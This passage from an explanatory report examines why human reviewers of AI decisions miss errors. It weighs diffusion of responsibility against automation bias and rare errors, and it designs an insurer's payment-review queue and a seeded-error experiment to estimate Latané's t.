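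In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also decided faster and more accurately, since the AI had removed the wrong answers. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options, so an AI that ruled out two or four actions had not noticeably diluted it. Every condition involved one person and one AI, so a formula based on how many were involved can't explain why responsibility fell only when people had no real choice. That fall seems to reflect a loss of control, which is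 different from expecting someone else to act.

Like the bank's software that blocks faulty payments, an AI feels no pressure from a manager, so it does not add to Latané's N. But it can catch errors, so the calculation of how many errors a team catches includes it as an extra chance to catch each one.

Even as an extra chance to catch a dangerous command, a human reviewer may add little to a good automated check. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the check, even though they worked without it and so could not have been relying on it.

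### When relying on the AI is reasonable

Suppose a check costs the insurer $3 of an employee's time and catches 70% of faulty payments, each of which would lose $1,000. If 2% of payments are faulty, the average check saves $14. If an accurate AI check first reduces that share to 0.2%, the human check saves only $1.40, less than it costs. For payments of $10,000, the human check again saves $14 and is well worth doing.

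Chanda and colleagues' results also show that relying on a model can be reasonable for the average item and still defeat the purpose of an oversight queue, which is to catch errors. Their published counts imply that the language model was right in about 87.5% of decisions. If the physicians had copied it every time, they would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved by using their own judgement, but they would have caught none of the model's errors.

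It is also reasonable only if the reviewer can tell how accurate the system is. Cigna's doctors would have learned of wrong denials mainly through appeals, and the company expected one patient in 20 to appeal.

Reliance on an accurate AI resembles diffusion because in both cases a person checks less when they expect someone or something else to catch errors. But reasonable reliance depends on how accurate the other check is, which Latané's formula leaves out; it uses only N, the number of people who share the demand. Replacing an AI that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time should make a sensible reviewer check less, even though N stays the same. A defender of Latané's fuller theory could call the better AI a stronger fellow target of the demand, but would then need to explain why a machine counts as a target.

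The table lists factors that should affect the share of errors each reviewer misses. An operator can measure that share with seeded items. The predictions assume that everything else stays the same. Several causes can operate at once, and may have done so in Anthropic's trial, where dangerous commands were rare and sessions were long.

| Cause | What should change the miss rate | What should make no difference |
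|---|---|---|
| Diffusion among human reviewers | How many people the reviewer believes could catch the same error; the prospect of individual feedback | Hiring more people to check separate slices |
| No demand for accuracy | Whether managers reward catching errors or clearing items | The number of sharers |
| Rare errors | The share of faulty items among those the reviewer sees or receives feedback on | A second reviewer, if faulty items remain as common |
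| Falling vigilance | Breaks, and the time since the last one | A second reviewer, if both have worked equally long |
| Too little time | The minutes available for each item | A second reviewer, if the minutes per item stay the same |
| Automation bias | Whether the reviewer decides before seeing the recommendation; how convincing its evidence looks | The number of human sharers |
| Reasonable reliance on an AI | The AI's known accuracy; the cost of a missed error | The number of AI checks, if their combined accuracy stays the same |

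## Setting up a queue and testing it for diffusion

The insurer can remove several of these causes in how it sets up its queue, then test whether the number of sharers still makes a difference. It should first decide how many people check each payment, because most later choices depend on that.

### One reviewer or two

A second check costs as much as the first but can stop only the errors that the first reviewer misses. Suppose again that a check costs $3, that 2% of payments are faulty and that a lone reviewer catches 70% of those. If two reviewers each work as hard as they would alone and miss errors independently, the second check pays for itself once a faulty payment would lose the insurer about $710. That threshold rises to about $1,070 if t is 0.22, and to about $1,970 if t is 0.41, as it was for the Berlin pairs. Errors that neither reviewer can see would raise it further. The insurer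 could therefore assign most payments to one employee each and keep redundant review for the largest. The evidence that giving reviewers separate shares of the work prevents diffusion is fairly good for small groups but sparse for teams of hundreds.

Guarding against dishonesty is a separate reason for having two reviewers. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that organisations should design oversight assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, much as democracies limit terms of office and let courts review decisions. He expects collective decisions to protect against bad motives, but is much less sure that they make overseers more competent. The risk that an employee might take a bribe to approve a false invoice is a reason to require two approvals, even if the second reviewer catches no additional honest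 errors. Laux had mainly public bodies in mind, and wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, but this argument also applies to an insurer.

Some queues are too long for anyone to review every item. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), discusses reviewing a representative sample instead. Sampling takes less work, but reviewers see decisions only after they have taken effect, and nobody may notice an error outside the sample. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

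The insurer could also combine the two approaches by giving each payment to one employee and sending a random 5% to a second. Payments would then have an average of 1.05 reviewers each. If Latané's law applies to that average, even a t of 0.41 would reduce the first reviewer's effort by only 2%. It is an open question whether people respond this way to a small chance of a second check.

### A named owner for each item

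The software should show one employee's name next to each payment, even when two people check it, so that somebody has to act if the payment stalls. Meta's randomized trial is good evidence that naming a person speeds up review, but it did not measure whether reviewers catch more errors.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include explicit assignment in their definition of human oversight. They provide a template for organisations to record each overseer's duties, the thresholds for intervening and how to escalate a problem. When they filled it in for an employer whose AI scores recorded job interviews, they noticed that responsibility could diffuse between two officially designated overseers.

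Their example includes a hiring manager who judges whether each applicant's AI score is usable and a technician who monitors the whole system. A manager who sees garbled transcripts from applicants with strong accents might assume that the technician's dashboard already shows the problem, while the technician waits for the manager to report it. The exercise shows that writing duties down can expose such a gap, but it was not an experiment and doesn't measure how often these gaps occur.

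The employee who owns a payment may be ill or busy, so the insurer needs a deputy for each employee and a deadline after which the payment moves to that deputy. If the deputy can see the payment from the start, each of them can leave it to the other. When nobody acts in time, the software should hold the payment, even though a customer may then wait longer for money they are owed.

The owner should also have to record a decision. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had graded student tests, and then to design a better screen for the job in four groups. Two groups left out the choice to accept or reject each test and kept only a button to finish the whole task, because they did not want overseers to regrade everything. In an approval queue, that design would not show whether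 the owner had checked a payment or never opened it.

### What a second reviewer may see

When two employees check a payment, neither should see the other's verdict before recording their own, because second inspectors in Cymek's experiments checked less carefully when their partner was reliable.

The EDPS uses the term "four-eyes principle" for having a second person check a decision. It considers sequential review well suited to work that allows time for deliberation. For fast, safety-critical work, it favors parallel review, in which neither person knows the other's decision. But timing and visibility are separate choices, since a second reviewer can start an hour after the first and still not know what the first decided.

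If the software forwards only approved payments, the second reviewer knows that a colleague approved every one, even with the verdict removed from the screen. To blind the second reviewer, the insurer has to forward the rejected payments as well. Suppose the first reviewer catches 70% of the faulty payments and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. That makes 63 rejections in every 1,000 payments, so the second reviewer would read 1,000 instead of 937, about 7% more.

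Once both reviewers have decided, the software can show each of them the other's verdict. This might preserve the extra care that first inspectors took when they knew a colleague would see their marks, although the experiments did not try the combination. It would also restore some of the contact between colleagues that two of the four grading groups asked for. One participant felt safer making decisions because they could share responsibility for the outcome. This feeling may make the job more pleasant, but Darley and Latané blamed a similar one for bystanders' inaction.

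The insurer must also decide when to show reviewers the AI agent's recommendation. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) discuss having people reach their own view first. They report that making people think about a case for some time before deciding seems to partly counter the machine's influence, but that people then accept the system less readily. It also takes longer, so the insurer may want to reserve it for payments where a wrong recommendation would be expensive.

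### Enough minutes for each item

The graders in the workshops had 20 minutes to oversee 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by regrading every answer by hand, which they later said was inefficient and impossible to finish. They then thought of ways to check only some of the tests. Several were sensible, such as looking at borderline cases or at tests with no points or full points, but some participants also considered checking whichever tests were easiest or most fun.

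If the insurer's employees don't have time to check everything, their manager should decide which payments get a full check. Otherwise each employee will make that choice privately, and the tedious payments may get the least attention. At four minutes a payment, 50 employees can check 750 an hour. If the AI agents produce 1,000 an hour, the insurer needs 67 employees or has to leave a quarter of the payments unchecked. Either way, it will know how many payments nobody has checked.

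The time needed for a review depends on the task. The insurer could give experienced employees some payments with known errors and no time limit, and see when spending longer stops helping them catch more errors. Disabling the "approve" button for the first minute is a weaker measure, since an employee can wait without reading.

Targets can make reviewers rush even when they have plenty of time. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally required to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

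### Results for each reviewer

Of these measures, individual feedback has the best experimental support for preventing diffusion. Each employee should regularly learn what share of seeded errors they caught and how many sound payments they wrongly rejected, next to the team's averages. The main drawback is the work of producing believable seeded items. The feedback also reduces goodwill somewhat if employees think their manager is trying to trap them.

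Reporting rules can also affect what employees decide. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override an AI may let a wrong output stand. An insurer that requires a written reason for every rejection but none for approvals makes approval the easier choice. It could also require reasons for a random sample of approvals.

Someone other than the team's manager should do the scoring, because a manager who wants the team to look good has a reason to choose easy errors. Laux recommends rotating auditors so that they don't grow too close to the organisations they audit, but notes that rotation can reduce their expertise. The same trade-off applies to whoever writes the insurer's seeded items, since a newcomer may not know what a convincing false invoice looks like.

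### When reviewers disagree

Having a third person settle disagreements between two reviewers can lose most of what the second reviewer adds. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 70% of errors. If either of the two can block a payment, together they stop 91% of the faulty ones. If a third reviewer of the same ability decides when they disagree, the three stop only 78%, because the third reviewer releases some payments that a colleague had correctly rejected.

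The vote does prevent many false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound payments, two reviewers who can each block a payment hold up almost 10% of them, while a majority of three holds up less than 1%. The third person would review about 100 of every 1,000 payments, about eight of them faulty.

A better procedure gives the third reviewer the evidence as well as the two verdicts. The employee who rejected the payment should point to the problem, such as a bank account that changed the day before. Confirming an error is often easier than finding it, so the third reviewer will then probably uphold far more than 70% of the correct rejections, though this is an expectation and not an experimental result.

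Laux instead argues that a group of two is almost always too small to gain accuracy by pooling its members' judgements, and would add a third. That makes sense for matters of opinion, such as whether a job applicant was treated fairly, but not for hidden errors, where one person who finds the problem is enough.

Whoever settles disagreements must also be free to side against the AI. The EDPS describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The rules let advisers override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. At the insurer, disagreements should go to someone whose targets don't depend on how fast payments go out.

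### Seeded items at airports

Airport security has used seeded items the longest. A technique called threat image projection (TIP) inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The security officer at the screen does not know which bags contain one. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), the officer gets a message after spotting a projected image, after failing to respond to one within a set time, and after raising an alarm over a bag that doesn't contain one.

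Many countries require TIP, and airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. The EDPS recommends it as a way to keep overseers engaged, but gives no figures for how many more threats officers catch because of it. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2018) states that TIP increases officers' attention and motivation. Any gain in detection would be hard to measure, because real bombs are too rare for an airport to count how many its officers miss, and better scores on projected images may only mean that officers have learned to recognize projections. Practitioners widely rely on the scores, but little research has established that they are reliable and valid.

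Recognizable fakes are a known problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had officers rate a representative sample of projected images. They judged that 24% had visual flaws from the projection, 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, and 34% had at least one of these problems. Because the officers were looking for flaws, they may have noticed more than they would at a busy checkpoint.

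Fakes like these would inflate the insurer's estimate of how many errors employees catch and make diffusion look weaker than it is. If employees recognized a third of the seeded payments at a glance and always rejected them, someone who catches 60% of real errors would score 73%. Employees would also catch those fakes however many colleagues shared the payment, so a true t of 0.22 would be measured as 0.12.

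An invented supplier with no payment history is easy to recognize, so the insurer would do better to copy a real, sound payment and change one detail to reproduce a mistake its AI agents have made. Each copy also needs a hidden marker that blocks the payment even if every reviewer approves it.

Seeded items also make errors seem more common than they really are. If the insurer adds one seeded payment to every 50 an employee sees, the share of faulty payments roughly doubles, from 2% to 4%. As in Epping and colleagues' experiment with feedback images, employees may then catch more errors and raise more false alarms. Keeping the seeding rate constant all year would make the measured catch rate match everyday performance, but it would also cause some extra false alarms. If the insurer tells employees straight away when an error was a test, someone who has found thirty errors and learned that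 nearly all were planted may take the next real one less seriously.

A few seeded items give only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. An employee who catches 70% of errors overall will usually score between 50% and 90% on 20 seeded items. Narrowing that range to about 60% to 80% takes about 80 items, or almost three months for an employee who reviews 1,500 payments a month. Hofer and Schwaninger likewise recommend using aggregated data to judge individual officers.

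### Sending items to one, two, four or eight people

To test Latané's law, the insurer should randomly assign comparable payments to one, two, four or eight employees and tell them truthfully how many people will check each one. The screen could read "You are one of four people checking this payment." Any employee can block a payment, and nobody sees a colleague's verdict. Live payments need the same mix of labels as seeded ones, because if only seeded payments went to eight people, employees could recognize them by the label.

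Everything else that affects detection has to stay the same:

- Each employee gets the same number of payments per hour, whichever label they carry. Otherwise a heavier workload could look like diffusion.
- Seeded errors make up the same share of payments under every label, and each one appears under all four labels, to different employees. Hard errors then can't pile up under one label.
- The AI agent's summary and recommendation look the same throughout.

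Employees could see all four labels mixed together in one shift, or work with one label for a week at a time. Mixing them rules out differences between shifts as an explanation, but employees may save their attention for payments that only they will check. The students in Barefoot and colleagues' study did something similar when they counted some tones alone and others with a partner. Weekly blocks in random order avoid this problem and are closer to how a real queue works. Employees may carry habits from one week into the next, though, so the insurer should leave out the first day or two of each block.

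If employees expect individual scores on the seeded items, the test may remove the diffusion it is meant to measure, because that kind of feedback restored effort in Berlin. The insurer should run the test with the kind of feedback it plans to use. To measure how much individual feedback helps, it can give half the employees only a team score during the test and compare the two halves.

The main result is the share of seeded errors that each employee catches. The insurer should also record the share caught by at least one of the employees sharing a review, since this determines how many faulty payments go out. Time spent per payment and the number of documents opened measure effort.

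False alarm rates help explain why detection falls. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to oversight, treats how well people tell faulty items from sound ones separately from how readily they reject items. Under its standard assumptions, an employee who catches 70% of errors with 5% false alarms is as good at telling them apart as one who catches 60% with 2.8%, but the second is less willing to reject items. If the catch rate falls from 70% to 60% while false alarms stay at 5%, employees have become worse at distinguishing errors, as would happen if they checked less carefully.

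Unclaimed payments need a separate trial, because an assigned payment already has an owner. In this trial, the software shows each payment to one, two, four or eight employees, and the first to open it locks it. Suppose that after an hour, 20% of payments remain unclaimed when one employee can see them and 8% when four can. If the four decide independently, each has a 47% chance of being willing to claim a payment, compared with 80% for someone alone. That gives a t of 0.39, even though fewer payments remain unclaimed.

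### Estimating t

Taking logarithms of both sides of Latané's formula gives

log I = log s − t log N

so if the law holds, a plot of log effort against log N is a straight line, and t is minus its slope. The insurer can put documents opened in place of I to get a t for effort, and the share of errors caught to get the t that matters for its losses.

Suppose employees catch 70% of seeded errors alone, 61% in pairs, 52% in groups of four and 44% in groups of eight. The best-fitting line gives a t of 0.22. The law predicts that each doubling of the group size cuts detection by the same proportion, here about 14%.

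A rise in detection with the number of sharers (a negative t) or a fall more than in proportion to it (a t above 1) would contradict the law. A flat line would be harder to interpret, because the law allows t to be as low as 0. But if the data ruled out any t above, say, 0.05, division of impact could not explain much rubber-stamping in this queue.

The shape of the decline is a stricter test. If employees in groups of one, two, four and eight caught 70%, 70%, 47% and 47%, the line would still give a t of 0.23, close to the first example. But the catch rate would stay the same with a second reviewer and drop sharply with four, as Tanford and Penrod's curve predicts. The insurer should therefore estimate t from groups of one, two and four and predict the result for eight before looking at it. The prediction is 45% in the first example, where the result is 44%, and 41% in the second, where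 the result is 47%.

Because the number of people reviewing each payment is assigned at random, a clear decline would show that sharing the review caused it, but not why. Employees might feel less responsible, or they might reason that a colleague's check makes theirs less useful.

### How many seeded items the test needs

The insurer must choose the smallest fall in detection it wants to be able to find. For a fall from 70% to 60%, which corresponds to a t of 0.22 when one reviewer becomes two, the usual formula is

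n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 0.70 and 0.60, and n is the number of verdicts on seeded items needed in each arm (each group size being compared). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if sharing has no effect. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much each catch rate varies by chance. The formula gives about 353 verdicts per arm.

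That figure assumes that every verdict is independent. But 20 verdicts from one careful employee resemble one another, so they contain less information than 20 from different people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that comes from differences between employees. A ρ of 0.05 means that employees' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With m verdicts from each employee, the sample has to grow by a factor of

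1 + (m − 1)ρ

which is called the design effect. For 20 verdicts each and a ρ of 0.05, it is 1.95. The insurer then needs about 690 verdicts per arm, or 35 employees. If employees differed twice as much, with a standard deviation of 20 points, it would need 82.

Comparing one reviewer with eight takes far fewer verdicts than comparing one with two, because the law predicts a bigger drop in the catch rate. The table gives the approximate number of verdicts needed per arm, before adjusting for the design effect, if a lone reviewer's catch rate is 70%.

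| True t | One reviewer against two | One against four | One against eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,900 | 1,560 | 730 |
| 0.14 | 830 | 230 | 120 |
| 0.22 | 360 | 110 | 55 |

A small t is therefore very hard to detect in pairs of reviewers. An insurer that compares one reviewer with two and finds no difference may have run too small a test.

Four arms of 35 would take 140 employees, but the insurer has 50. Four arms of about 12 would be too small however many seeded items each employee saw, because with a ρ of 0.05, each arm needs at least 18 employees to average out the differences between them. Two arms of 25 could work if each employee saw 46 seeded items.

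Having all 50 employees work under every label is more efficient, because the insurer can then compare each person with themselves, which largely cancels out differences in skill. If sharing affects everyone about equally, the test needs about 335 verdicts per label, or seven from each employee. If one payment in 50 is seeded, each employee would review 350 payments under each label and 1,400 in all, which takes about a month. Because many payments would be reviewed more than once, the 70,000 reviews would clear only about 33,000 payments, so the insurer should run the test in a quiet month or hire temporary staff.
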